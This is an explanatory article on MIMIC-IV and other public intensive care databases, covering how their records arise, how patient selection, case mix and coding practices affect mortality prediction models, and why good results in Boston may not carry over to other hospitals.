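# MIMIC-IV and other public hospital databases: what they can and cannot show about models used in other hospitals

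## What is MIMIC-IV, and why does so much research depend on it?

MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, fourth generation) is a free, de-identified database of patient records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers patients seen in the hospital's emergency department or intensive care units between 2008 and 2022. Researchers use it mostly to study critically ill patients, and many published models that predict their outcomes were built from it or its predecessor, MIMIC-III. A hospital considering one of these models needs to know how far a good result in Boston applies to its own patients, which depends a good deal on how the records were created.

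### Predicting death from the first day's data

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a ward for people whose lungs, heart, kidneys or other organs are failing or may soon fail. Staff watch each patient around the clock, and machines can take over breathing or clean the blood. Nearly everything the staff do leaves an entry in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file of each patient's measurements, orders, treatments, notes and bills.

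Suppose a woman of 71 arrives in the ICU with pneumonia. Over the first 24 hours the nurses chart her heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level, the laboratory reports on her blood, and a doctor starts antibiotics. At the end of that day the team would like to know how likely she is to die before she leaves the hospital. A prediction model is a formula that returns a number for this, say 18%. Inputs such as her age or her lowest blood pressure are the model's features. The outcome that the model learns to predict, here death in hospital, is its label. In logistic regression, a common type of model, the formula is

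log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where p is the risk of death, the x's are the features and the b's are weights. Training means searching for the weights that make the deaths and survivals in thousands of past stays as probable as possible. Neural networks put a far more flexible function in place of the weighted sum, but their weights come out of the same kind of search. Either way, the weights condense what happened to one particular collection of patients.

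Free models already exist for predicting whether critical care patients will die in hospital. One of them, GOSSIS-1, performs well in Australia, New Zealand and the United States, according to PhysioNet, the MIT-run website that distributes MIMIC-IV.

### How the records become a database

The data in MIMIC-IV come from two computer systems that hospital staff in Boston filled in as part of their work, not for research. One is the hospital-wide EHR, which holds laboratory results, prescriptions, orders and billing codes. The other is MetaVision, the ICUs' bedside software, which holds charted observations, infusions and fluid losses. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) describe in *MIMIC-IV* how they combined the two into one database.

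The MIMIC-IV team listed every patient admitted to the emergency department or an ICU from 2008 to 2022, and copied only those patients' rows from both of the hospital's record systems. They then reorganised the tables to make analysis easier and dropped the audit trails. They did no cleaning because they wanted the data to look as they do in a working hospital. A mistyped blood pressure may therefore still be there, and the team warns users to expect implausible values. Each research group has to write its own rules for what to discard, so two groups with the same question can end up with different patients. Users share scripts for common tasks in a public code repository, which reduces this problem for groups that use it.

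In the last step, the team de-identified the data. They removed the identifiers that US privacy law lists, replaced patient numbers with random ones, and moved every date to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. All of a patient's dates move by the same random amount, so two readings taken four hours apart are still four hours apart in MIMIC-IV. But two patients who both arrive in "2130" may have come to the hospital a decade apart. Users can therefore follow one person's illness hour by hour, but they cannot see an influenza season, how full the unit was on a given night, or the month in which the hospital changed a treatment protocol. For one reference year in each patient's record, Johnson and colleagues give the three-year window in which it actually fell (2008 to 2010, 2011 to 2013 and so on). They also put everyone over 89 into a single age group and remove any death more than a year after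 the last discharge.

Even the label in the running example has changed between versions. In version 1.0, the date-of-death field recorded only deaths in hospital. For version 2.0, the team matched patients to state death records, and the number of ICU patients with a date of death rose from 8,223 to 23,844. Studies that took "death" from that field in 2021 and in 2023 were therefore predicting different outcomes.

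Version 3.1, released in October 2024, covers 364,627 people, 546,028 hospitalisations and 94,458 ICU stays. The number of people is a little misleading for intensive care research, because 141,175 of them were only ever seen in the emergency department and 65,366, under a fifth, had an ICU stay. Version 3.0, released in July 2024, added data from 2020 to 2022, which raised the number of ICU stays from 73,181. Version 3.1 then corrected some errors, including laboratory codes that had been changed by accident. PhysioNet (2026) still listed 3.1 as the latest version in mid-November 2026.

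Access is free, but applicants must obtain credentials from PhysioNet, complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement. Under PhysioNet's terms, researchers may use the data only for lawful scientific research, may not share them or try to identify any person or institution, and must publish the code behind any openly published result. In July 2025 PhysioNet began blocking users in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries from certain controlled-access datasets, to comply with a US Department of Justice rule. In September 2025 it reminded users that the agreement forbids sending MIMIC data to outside language-model services that might retain them. In June 2026 it warned that staffing changes in its research group were causing long delays in reviewing applications.

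### The other public databases

Research on whether models work in other hospitals often uses three more databases. Of these, eICU is the one with many hospitals. *eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) describes over 200,000 ICU stays by some 139,000 patients in 2014 and 2015, at 208 US hospitals that subscribed to a remote-monitoring service run by the manufacturer Philips. Brusco (2023) reported an update with patients from 2020 and 2021, but the release on PhysioNet still stops at 2015.

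AmsterdamUMCdb comes from a Dutch university hospital. Its long-standing version has 23,106 admissions from 2003 to 2016 (Delange, 2026, *Overview of public healthcare databases*). Elbers (2026), in *AmsterdamUMCdb*, announced a much larger version with 78,000 admissions up to 2023, which the Amsterdam team expected to finish in 2026. Applicants for access need the signature of a practising intensive care doctor.

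HiRID is a Swiss database of more than 33,000 admissions to the intensive care department of Bern University Hospital (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*). The records run from 2008 to 2016. Their attraction is their detail, with one entry every two minutes according to PhysioNet.

The list of public hospital databases keeps growing. A Brazilian database in the MIMIC format covers 30,599 adults from one hospital, according to PhysioNet, and Elbers lists further collections in Austria, South Korea and the United States.

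### How much research rests on MIMIC

The best count for prediction models comes from Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*. They searched for every study published before December 2023 that used machine learning on routine records to predict whether an ICU patient was about to deteriorate, and found 572. Of these, 344 (60%) used some version of MIMIC and 119 used the eICU database.

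Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a broader review, *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, which covered 1,307 clinical studies that used the open ICU databases up to August 2022. Of these, 905 used MIMIC-III, 197 used MIMIC-IV, 196 used eICU, 6 used AmsterdamUMCdb and none used HiRID. Most of the studies (1,186) used only one database. Much of what people loosely call "MIMIC research" is therefore about patients whom the Boston hospital treated between 2001 and 2012.

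Prediction research depends heavily on data from one hospital, but most intensive care research does not use public databases. *Comparing Open-Access Database and Traditional Intensive Care Studies Using Machine Learning* compares 1,301 articles based on such databases with 145,426 others.

Part of the reason is technical. Delange points out that a single software system continuously captures most of the data in an ICU, whereas records from ordinary wards are thinner and scattered over several systems. Most hospitals now have their own research warehouse, but getting access to one takes lengthy regulatory steps. Elbers, who runs the Amsterdam database, says so few hospitals publish their data because clinicians regard it as their property, and hospitals see it as a source of revenue or a risk that someone will uncover poor practice. A database that requires only a course and a signature is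 very attractive by comparison. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California at Berkeley, interviewed in Merchant's *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard*, thinks that researchers give up their riskiest ideas first when access is slow and expensive, and that PhysioNet makes those ideas easier to try.

Easy access also makes it easy to produce papers that nobody needs. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, found 2.3 times as many articles on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV in 2025 as in 2022, well above the forecast from earlier years. Titles had also become more alike, with 29% containing "mimic-iv", up from 8%. They interpreted this as a sign of mass production by paper mills, businesses that write manuscripts for sale. These counts don't show whether any particular paper came from a paper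 mill, and new versions of the database would have led to some of the increase anyway. But ten MIMIC papers that agree are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because they use data from the same hospital and often the same patients.

### What "the model works" can mean

Researchers usually measure a prediction model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose a model gives risks of 40% and 15% to two patients who die, and 20%, 10% and 5% to three who survive. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived, and the patient who died has the higher risk in all but one, where the risks are 15% and 20%. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. The median among the prediction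 studies that Kallout and colleagues collected was similar, at 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the established bedside scores that some of those studies used for comparison.

AUROC depends only on the order of the risks. Dividing all five by ten leaves it at 0.83, though the patient at 40% now appears to be at 4%. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs, reveals this error. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 10% each and 20 of them die, it is well calibrated for that group. If 40 die, it underestimates the risk by half, and a doctor who relies on it will consistently underestimate the risk too, however good the AUROC. The literature is weak on calibration. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that 82 of the 84 studies that tested a model at a new hospital reported AUROC, and the other measures common in these studies, such as sensitivity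 and accuracy, do not assess calibration either.

Both measures also depend on whose records the testers use. Suppose a team trains the first-day model on 8,000 Boston patients. Internal validation tests it on, say, 2,000 other Boston patients from the same years, and temporal validation on 2,000 who came to the same hospital later. External validation uses 2,000 patients of a different hospital. The results might be an AUROC of 0.86, 0.84 and 0.79, with 10% of patients predicted to die each time and 10%, 11% and 16% actually dying. (The figures are invented, to show how the three can come apart.)

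MIMIC-IV is best suited to internal validation. Researchers still have to split the data by patient, because the 65,366 ICU patients account for 94,458 stays. A model trained on a patient's first stay and tested on the second has an unfair advantage. Temporal validation is possible only in the coarse three-year windows, for instance by training on patients up to 2019 and testing on those from 2020 to 2022. External validation requires data from another hospital.

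People who say that a model works may therefore mean any of three things: it predicts well for held-out patients at the development hospital, whose records the team used to build it; it predicts well at a target hospital, where somebody wants to use it; or patients do better when staff use it. Internal validation supports only the first claim. The second needs a test on the target hospital's patients, or at least on patients much like them.

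Validation on stored records cannot show whether a model benefits patients. If the model correctly gives the woman with pneumonia a risk of 90%, but her doctors already knew her risk and were doing all they could, the prediction changes nothing for her. To find out whether the model helps, researchers have to compare patients whose staff have it with similar patients whose staff do not. Elbers describes nine steps from a clinical problem to a model in routine use. Validation is the fifth, followed by testing in real time and fitting the model into the ward's work, and the evaluation of clinical outcomes is the eighth.

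A tool might also help patients in Boston but be useless in Bern, and its failure in Bern would not be a reason to avoid using it in Boston.

### How hospitals differ

Transporting a model means using it unchanged in another hospital. It may not work as well there because, according to Rockenschaub and colleagues, hospitals differ in the patients they see, the care they provide and the systems in which they document both. To separate these differences, let X be a patient's actual condition at the end of the first day and Y be death in hospital. P(X) is then the mix of conditions among a hospital's patients, P(Y|X) is the chance that a patient in a given condition dies there, and the recording process turns X into the entries R in the EHR.

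The model never sees X. It learns P(Y|R), the risk of death given the record. If the record carries no information about the outcome beyond what the patient's condition already implies, then

P(Y|R) = Σₓ P(Y|X = x) · P(X = x|R)

and the last term, the chance that a patient with this record is really in condition x, depends both on how common x is and on how staff record it. A change in any one of the three can make the learned risks wrong.

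Start with the patients. A different case mix, or P(X), can lower the AUROC even when every single prediction is right. At one hospital half the patients have a true risk of 1% and half a risk of 50%. At another, half are at 10% and half at 30%. Give a model the exact risk of each patient, count ties as half, and its AUROC is 0.82 at the first hospital and 0.66 at the second. Nothing is wrong with the model there. The patients are simply more alike, and so harder to rank. (It also works the other way: a model can gain AUROC at a hospital whose patients vary more.)

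Differences in treatment between hospitals change P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given a patient's characteristics. A woman with pneumonia might have a 20% risk of death in one hospital and 12% in another that puts patients like her on a ventilator sooner or has more nurses at night. If the odds of death are lower by the same factor for everybody, the model still ranks patients correctly, and recalibration, which adjusts its predicted risks to local death rates, is enough to correct it. A difference that affects only some patients is harder to correct. If a hospital cannot offer dialysis, for example, patients with failing kidneys will do worse than the model predicts while everyone else does as predicted, so the model will rank patients incorrectly.

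The recording process is the least visible of the three, and it can distort a model's predictions even when patients and treatment are identical. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 ICU patients, of whom 100 are in shock and 900 are not, and that 40% of those in shock and 5% of the others die. Doctors at the development hospital order a lactate test for everyone in shock and for 100 of the others. Of these 200 patients, 45 die, so a model learns that having a lactate test on file goes with a 22.5% risk of death. The target hospital tests everyone on arrival, so there the same entry goes with a risk of 8.5% (85 deaths among 1,000 patients). The observation pattern (whether, when and how often staff measure something) reflected doctors' concern at the development hospital, but it carries no information at the target hospital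 because every patient is tested.

This happens in the eICU database, where a unit's data reach the central archive only through software links that Pollard and colleagues call interfaces. There are separate interfaces for vital signs, laboratory results and other data, and not every unit has all of them. Patients in a unit without the laboratory interface have no blood results on file, even if staff drew blood every morning. A model that treats a missing test as a sign that nobody was worried will underestimate those patients' risk.

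## Which patients are in the data, and who is left out?

Hospitals differ in their patients, treatment and record-keeping. Differences in patients are the easiest to examine, because much of the selection of patients into the data follows written rules. A model trained on MIMIC-IV learns only from patients who came to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, met the MIMIC-IV team's criteria for the database, and met the criteria of the study that trained the model.

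### People who come to one Boston hospital

Beth Israel Deaconess is a teaching hospital of Harvard Medical School. In 2012 it had 499 staffed beds and was the seventh largest hospital in Massachusetts, according to CHIA, the state's health statistics agency. It treated 35% of inpatient cases from neighbouring Brookline and 10% of those from Quincy, further south.

By 2019 the hospital had 720 beds, a top-level trauma centre for adults and one of the state's nine organ transplant programmes, according to CHIA's *Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center*. Its case mix index, which rises with the resources that patients need, was 1.45, compared with 1.16 for the whole state and an average of 1.56 for academic hospitals. So its patients needed more care than those at a typical Massachusetts hospital, but less than those at its academic peers. A small community hospital sends patients with major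 injuries and transplant candidates elsewhere, so its ICU treats the patients its doctors felt able to care for.

### The database's own rules

MIMIC-IV holds only emergency and intensive care patients. Someone who came in for a planned hip replacement, recovered on an ordinary ward and never needed emergency care is not included. The hospital's EHR held 590,325 people when the MIMIC-IV team matched it with death records for an earlier release, and version 2.0 of MIMIC-IV contained 315,460. Planned, uncomplicated inpatients are mostly missing, which matters to a hospital that wants a model for all its inpatients.

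*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team also left out anyone younger than 18 at their first visit and anyone on a list of people who need extra privacy protection. Version 1.0 included newborns, but the team removed them in version 2.0 and planned to publish their records separately. In version 2.2, the ICU patients had a mean age of 65, and women accounted for 44% of ICU stays. Patients died in hospital in 11.6% of ICU stays, compared with 2.1% of all hospital admissions in that version.

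Johnson and colleagues withheld 15,748 people, about 5% of the total, and their 3,762 ICU stays from version 2.1 of MIMIC-IV (November 2022) to keep as a private test set. Two months later, in version 2.2, they changed which people they withheld, so studies using the two versions do not cover quite the same patients. If the team chose these people at random, removing them makes the database slightly smaller without biasing it.

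Linking MIMIC-IV to the hospital's other public collections skews the patient sample. The chest X-ray collection, for instance, covers only 2011 to 2016, and only patients who were admitted to the emergency department. A team that trains a model on both X-rays and blood tests therefore leaves out people who went straight to the ICU after a planned operation, and everyone treated during the COVID-19 pandemic. The MIMIC-IV team warns users about this.

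### The 48-hour rule

Researchers then add their own selection rules. Many studies of death in hospital keep only patients who spent at least 48 hours in the ICU, which gives every patient a record of the same length. This convention comes from a widely used benchmark on MIMIC-III. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) measured the rule's effect on version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV, starting with the first ICU stay of every adult.

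| Group | Patients | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All first ICU stays | 65,366 | about 7,090 |
| Stayed 48 hours or more (the study's cohort) | 31,142 | about 4,170 |
| Died in the ICU before 48 hours | 1,994 | 1,994 |
| Left the ICU before 48 hours, died later in hospital | 926 | 926 |
| Left the ICU before 48 hours, survived | 31,292 | 0 |
| Length of stay or outcome missing | 12 | unknown |

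(The two approximate figures follow from the cohort's death rate of 13.4%.)

The rule removes 52% of the patients. Most of them recovered quickly, but 2,920 died, which is about 41% of all the deaths in the table. The cohort therefore leaves out both the patients who were soon well enough to leave and those who died in the first two days.

Keeping only first stays can exclude patients who had a longer stay later. Uddin and colleagues dropped patients whose first stay was short and did not use a later stay instead, so their cohort leaves out somebody who left the unit after a day, deteriorated on the ward and came back for two weeks.

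In a different group of patients, the same threshold can remove mainly sicker patients. Cummins, Gerber and colleagues (2025), in *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke*, kept 3,489 admissions for strokes caused by a blocked artery, of which 13.8% ended in death. They dropped 304 patients with less than 48 hours of data, and 104 of those (34%) had died. By comparison, about 8.5% of the patients Uddin and colleagues dropped had died. Readers therefore need to know how many patients a rule removed, and how many of those died, to tell whether it left the cohort sicker or healthier.

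Testing a model at other hospitals does not show how it performs on excluded patients if the test excludes the same kinds of patients. Uddin and colleagues also tested their model on eICU and correctly applied the same rule there, which only 55,274 of 138,868 first adult stays met. A good result on those stays applies only to patients who were still in intensive care after two days, and Uddin and colleagues state plainly that the model is not intended for anyone else.

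### What such a model can say at hour one

Take the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia again, one hour after she reaches the ICU. The model of Uddin and colleagues cannot assess her yet, because it needs measurements from 48 hours. Suppose a hospital gets round this by training a new model on the same 31,142 patients, using only what staff recorded in the first hour. That model would estimate her risk of death on the assumption that she will still be in the unit in two days, which nobody knows at hour one. If r is her record so far, the risk that her doctors want is

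P(death | r) = P(stays 48 h | r) · P(death | r, stays 48 h) + P(does not | r) · P(death | r, does not)

and the model supplies only one of the four terms on the right. For the average patient the damage is modest. The cohort's death rate of 13.4% and the dropped patients' 8.5% combine to about 10.9%, so the cohort overstates the risk by roughly a quarter.

Leaving out patients who die or leave within 48 hours can greatly distort risk estimates for individual patients. Suppose 100 people arrive in deep shock. Within two days 40 die, and 15 of the remaining 60 die later in the unit. Their true risk of death at arrival is 55%, but in the cohort it is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Suppose also that 100 people arrive after a routine operation. The next day 90 leave and survive, while 10 stay because of complications and 2 of them die. Their true risk is 2%, but in the cohort it is 20%. A model trained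 on the cohort would predict similar risks for a patient in deep shock and one waking up from routine surgery.

Studies can have decent reasons for dropping short stays. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) made predictions at 24 hours and required a stay of at least 30 hours, to exclude patients who were already about to die or move to a ward. Predictions for those patients would be of little use because the outcome is already obvious. But a team that wants predictions at hour one has to train on everyone who was there at hour one, including the 1,994 who died early.

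### Four databases, four kinds of intensive care

The databases differ even before a study applies its rules for including patients. Most figures in the table below come from Rockenschaub and colleagues, but the death rates for all stays come from *Systematic Review and Comparison of Publicly Available ICU Data Sets* (Sauer, Dam and colleagues, 2022).

| | MIMIC-IV | eICU | AmsterdamUMCdb | HiRID |
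|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical admissions | 34% | 19% | 72% | not given |
| Median ICU stay | 48 hours | 42 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Died in the ICU, all stays | 8.6% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 6.1% |
| Died in the ICU, stays of 30 hours or more | 7.3% | 5.5% | 15.8% | 8.2% |
| White, where staff recorded race | 76% | 78% | no data on race | no data on race |

The two rows of death rates show how much a minimum length of stay can change the result. Amsterdam's rate rises from 9.9% to 15.8% because about half of its stays are too short to be included, and most of those are probably people who spent one night in the unit after an operation. In Boston the rate falls. The two papers used different versions of MIMIC-IV and counted slightly differently, so small gaps between the rows mean little. The surgical share also depends on who classifies the admissions. Sauer and colleagues put it at 49%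 for Amsterdam and 54% for HiRID.

Amsterdam still has the sickest patients when only urgent admissions are compared. In Amsterdam, 18.3% of these patients died in the ICU, compared with 8.9% in Boston and 6.2% in eICU. Staff in Amsterdam put 83% of patients on a ventilator and gave 69% vasopressors, which are drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. In eICU the figures were 21% and 12%. On the SOFA scale, which rates the failure of six organ systems for a total of up to 24 points, the median first-day score was 7 in Amsterdam and 2 in Boston. The recorded rates of sepsis and kidney injury also differ, partly because of how researchers define these conditions.

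Sauer and colleagues attribute the gaps to differences in treatment, in admission criteria and in how hospitals organise intensive care. Doctors decide who goes to the ICU, and their decision depends on what else is available. When ICU beds are scarce, doctors keep them for people who need a machine to stay alive and send everyone else to a ward, but when there are plenty, they also use them to watch people who might get worse. The eICU database includes step-down units, which sit between intensive care and an ordinary ward. Some hospitals also routinely send patients to the ICU for a night after a major operation.

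A hospital in a country with few ICU beds that adopts a model trained in Boston will use it mostly on sicker patients of a kind that is rare in its training data. The reverse case may be worse. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite earlier work in which sepsis models lost accuracy, particularly when models trained on European patients were used on American ones. They suggest that models trained on sicker patients may not transfer to milder cases.

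The choice of databases is widening. In *Sharing is caring*, Jagesar, Dam and colleagues (2025) found seven public databases of adult ICU patients, including one from Zigong in China that holds only patients with infections. The seven differ notably in admission types and in how often patients needed organ support.

### Why case mix alone moves the AUROC

*Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) derives the general form of the earlier example, in which a model with perfect risks had an AUROC of 0.82 in one hospital and 0.66 in the other. Each patient's score is the model's log-odds of death, log(p / (1 − p)). The derivation assumes that scores are normally distributed with mean m₁ among patients who die and mean m₀ among survivors, with the same standard deviation s in both groups.

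Pick one patient who died and one who survived. The difference between their scores has mean m₁ − m₀ and standard deviation s√2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so

AUROC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Under these assumptions, each extra point of score raises the log-odds of death by (m₁ − m₀)/s². But the score already is the log-odds, so in a correct model one extra point must raise the log-odds by exactly one. Hence m₁ − m₀ = s², and

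AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

If only the spread of risk among the patients changes, from s = 1.5 to s = 1, the AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.76. The formula does not include the death rate.

The approximation is reasonably accurate on real patients. Austin and Steyerberg tested it on 9,298 heart attack patients in Ontario hospitals. For a model with about thirty patient characteristics, the formula gave an AUROC of 0.855, and the measured value was 0.853. The error was larger for a model that used only age (0.790 against a measured 0.759), probably because age is further from a normal distribution than a sum of many characteristics is.

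Inclusion rules directly affect a model's AUROC. Researchers who exclude both quick recoveries and early deaths remove the patients who are easiest to rank, so their model can have a lower AUROC than an equally good one tested on all admissions.

A stable AUROC can also hide a loss in performance. In the experiments of Rockenschaub and colleagues, a sepsis model built on eICU had an AUROC of about 0.75 there and 0.77 on MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV reached about 0.82. The Boston patients in MIMIC-IV were easier to rank, which hid the imported model's loss. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes the same problem with a statistical test that compares AUROCs to decide whether two populations are alike. The test gave a false alarm when only the case mix differed, and it missed weaker predictors when a more varied population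 made up for them.

Testers can separate the effect of case mix from the effect of the model by calculating what the AUROC would be at the new hospital if every predicted risk were correct. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.86 at the development hospital, its predicted risks at the new hospital imply 0.76, and the AUROC measured there is 0.72. Then 0.10 of the fall comes from the case mix and 0.04 from the model. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (2024) reports both a measured and an implied AUROC for patients with bleeding around the brain. This split depends on the accuracy of the predictions, though. If they are too extreme at the new hospital, they exaggerate the spread of risk and make the implied AUROC too high.

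### What small groups do to the estimates

Of the 75,652 MIMIC-IV stays that Rockenschaub and colleagues used, 51,575 were by White patients, 8,223 by Black patients, 2,225 by Asian patients and 5,514 by patients recorded as "other". The remaining 8,115 had no recorded race. Each further selection rule removes most of the stays in a group of several thousand. In the stroke study, 344 of the 3,489 patients were Black. The test set included 67 of these Black patients, of whom 12 died.

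Cummins and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.852 for White patients, 0.880 for Black patients, 0.913 for Hispanic patients and 0.974 for Asian patients in their test set of 698. They describe this as "good fairness", though they add that the small samples need further checking. The last two figures are weak evidence because they depend on very few deaths. Three of the 16 Asian patients died, which makes 39 pairs of a patient who died and one who survived. An AUROC of 0.974 means that the model ranked 38 of the 39 pairs correctly. Two of the 25 Hispanic patients died. If the model had ranked one of those two below 12 of the 23 survivors, the AUROC could not have been higher than 0.74.

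A common approximation gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.14 for the Hispanic group and 0.03 for the White group. By the same approximation, estimating an AUROC of 0.85 to within 0.05 takes roughly 100 deaths in the group. The entire stroke cohort, training and test patients together, contained 9 deaths among Hispanic patients and 17 among Asian patients, so no split of the data could have shown whether the model works as well for them as for other patients.

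Missing race entries make this harder. In the stroke study's training data, patients of unspecified race made up 18% of the survivors but 28% of the deaths. One plausible reason is that staff often cannot ask patients their race if they arrive unconscious and die soon afterwards. If so, some deaths of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients are counted in the unspecified group, and the recorded death rates for the named groups are too low. The model also had its lowest AUROC, 0.838, for patients of unspecified race.

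The Dutch and Swiss databases contain no data on race, so they cannot be used to test how well a model works for Black patients. The eICU database has 19,867 stays by Black patients. At its overall ICU death rate of 5.5%, about 1,100 of these would end in death, enough for a precise estimate across all its hospitals combined. But if those deaths were spread evenly over the 208 hospitals, each would have about five, far too few to show whether a model works for Black patients at any one of them.

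## What do the billing codes, charts and timestamps record?

Hospital staff recorded race, like everything else in MIMIC-IV, as part of their ordinary work. Doctors enter orders so that the pharmacy sends a drug, nurses chart temperatures so that the next shift can see them, and coders list diagnoses so that the hospital can send a bill. An entry shows that somebody did one of these tasks, and researchers have to infer from it what happened to the patient and when.

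### One afternoon in five tables

Take the woman with pneumonia again, on her first afternoon in the ICU. The times here are invented, but the tables are real.

| What happens | Table in MIMIC-IV | Time on the entry |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor orders an antibiotic at 14:10 | prescriptions | the period the order covers |
| A nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband at 15:25 | emar | 15:25 |
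| A nurse takes her temperature at 16:23 and confirms the entry at 16:40 | chartevents | often 16:00, with 16:40 as the storage time |
| The laboratory reports at 17:20 on blood drawn at 16:30 | labevents | 16:30, with 17:20 as the storage time |
| After she leaves, a coder reads her notes and lists her diagnoses | diagnoses_icd | none |

A drug order shows only what the doctor intended, which may differ from what the patient took. For this reason, *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), a set of programs that turns MIMIC-III into hourly data, leaves out prescriptions.

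A scan is better evidence that the patient received the drug, but Beth Israel Deaconess only introduced the scanners between 2014 and 2016. The documentation page for MIMIC's *emar* table gives 2011 to 2013 instead, so researchers should check which years have scans. A patient from 2009 has none, and if a missing scan is read as "no antibiotic", a model will learn that untreated pneumonia was common in the early years. Counting rows can also mislead, because when a nurse gives 200 mg as two 100 mg tablets, the detailed table gains three rows, one for the dose and one for each tablet.

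Timestamps also don't always show when a value was measured or became available. Nurses used to chart on paper in hourly blocks, and staff still often record a value from 04:23 under 04:00, according to *Time types* in the MIMIC-III documentation. Heart rate and other continuously monitored signs usually have exact times. The storage time, which records when staff confirmed a value, can be hours after the charted time. A model that uses everything charted in the first 24 hours may therefore include values that nobody had confirmed by then. MIMIC-III has no storage times for blood tests, whose results came straight from the laboratory's database, so researchers cannot tell whether the result of a sample taken at 23:30 was back by midnight. MIMIC-IV has storage times for laboratory results, but it keeps only the final report for bacterial cultures, although doctors usually get interim results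 and act on them.

Some charting follows the nurses' shifts. MIMIC-IV includes a list of ICU problems, with just over 1,000 different entries, which staff mostly fill in at the 7 am and 7 pm shift changes, according to Johnson and colleagues. A problem that starts at 8 pm may not appear until the next morning. De-identification moves dates by whole days but keeps the time of day, so a model can learn this pattern, which will differ in a hospital where shifts change at other hours.

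The item numbers that identify measurements can change between versions of a database. Version 3.0 of MIMIC-IV accidentally changed item numbers for laboratory tests, and version 3.1 reversed the changes. A program that found tests by item number in version 2.2 could therefore miss a test entirely in version 3.0, and its user might conclude that doctors had never ordered it. Any study that used version 3.0 should check that its laboratory features contain the tests they are named for.

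### How coders choose diagnoses

The codes in diagnoses_icd come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard list of codes for illnesses. MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* explains that the hospital bills for these diagnoses at discharge, and that trained staff choose the codes by reading the signed clinical notes. Staff can list up to 39 codes for one stay. Their order is only a rough guide to importance, since the billing department has little reason to rank them carefully.

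Coders may leave out a real illness, choose a more serious one than the notes support, or list a condition the doctors merely considered. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* describes these problems and adds that coding can vary with the type of admission. Emergency patients may get a code only for the complaint that brought them in, while inpatients also get codes for long-standing illnesses.

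On 1 October 2015, US hospitals switched from the ninth revision of the code list, ICD-9, to the more detailed ICD-10. All of MIMIC-III uses ICD-9, while MIMIC-IV contains both. Conversion tables exist, but converting a detailed code to a general one loses the detail, and the reverse requires a guess.

Changes in labelling can look like changes in patients. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Predicting in-hospital mortality after cardiac surgery using machine learning*, compared heart surgery patients in MIMIC-IV from 2008 to 2016 with those from 2017 to 2019. Emergency admissions fell from 21.2% to 8.2%, but urgent admissions rose from 31.9% to 44.1%, so their combined share barely changed (53.1% and 52.3%). In both periods, 2.1% of patients died. Staff most likely began to label many similar patients urgent instead of emergency. The logistic regression model had an AUROC of 0.848 in the earlier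 patients and 0.876 in the later ones, so a change in labels does not always damage a model, particularly when it relies mainly on age and blood tests.

Coding differs even more between hospitals. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared children's admissions at SickKids in Toronto and at Stanford in California from 2018 to 2022. They checked how often coders had recorded seven conditions that a blood test can establish, such as dangerously high potassium.

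| | SickKids, Toronto | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Children's admissions | 59,298 | 24,639 |
| Severely high potassium in a blood test | 810 (1.4%) | 588 (2.4%) |
| Diagnosis code for high potassium | 38 (0.1%) | 353 (1.4%) |

Even if every code belonged to a child with a severe result, coders recorded at most 5% of the severe cases in Toronto and at most 60% at Stanford. Guo and colleagues found that, after adjusting for age, the odds of having the code were 18 times higher at Stanford. The gap was smaller for the other six conditions, but Stanford's coders recorded all of them more often. On average across the two children's groups and a third group of Stanford adults, only about a fifth of the cases that blood tests showed had a code, though patients with normal tests rarely had one.

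Some of the difference may come from the researchers' searches, which had to differ because the two hospitals store their data differently. Payment may also matter, since US hospitals are often paid according to the diagnoses they list. Whatever the cause, a model trained at Stanford to interpret a missing potassium code would be wrong about most of the affected children in Toronto.

### Using discharge codes to predict a death

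A more basic problem arises when researchers use diagnosis codes to predict an event during the same hospital stay. Coders assign these codes after the patient has gone home or died, so the codes don't exist on the first day, when doctors want the prediction, and some of them describe the death itself. This is called label leakage, because the features contain information about the outcome.

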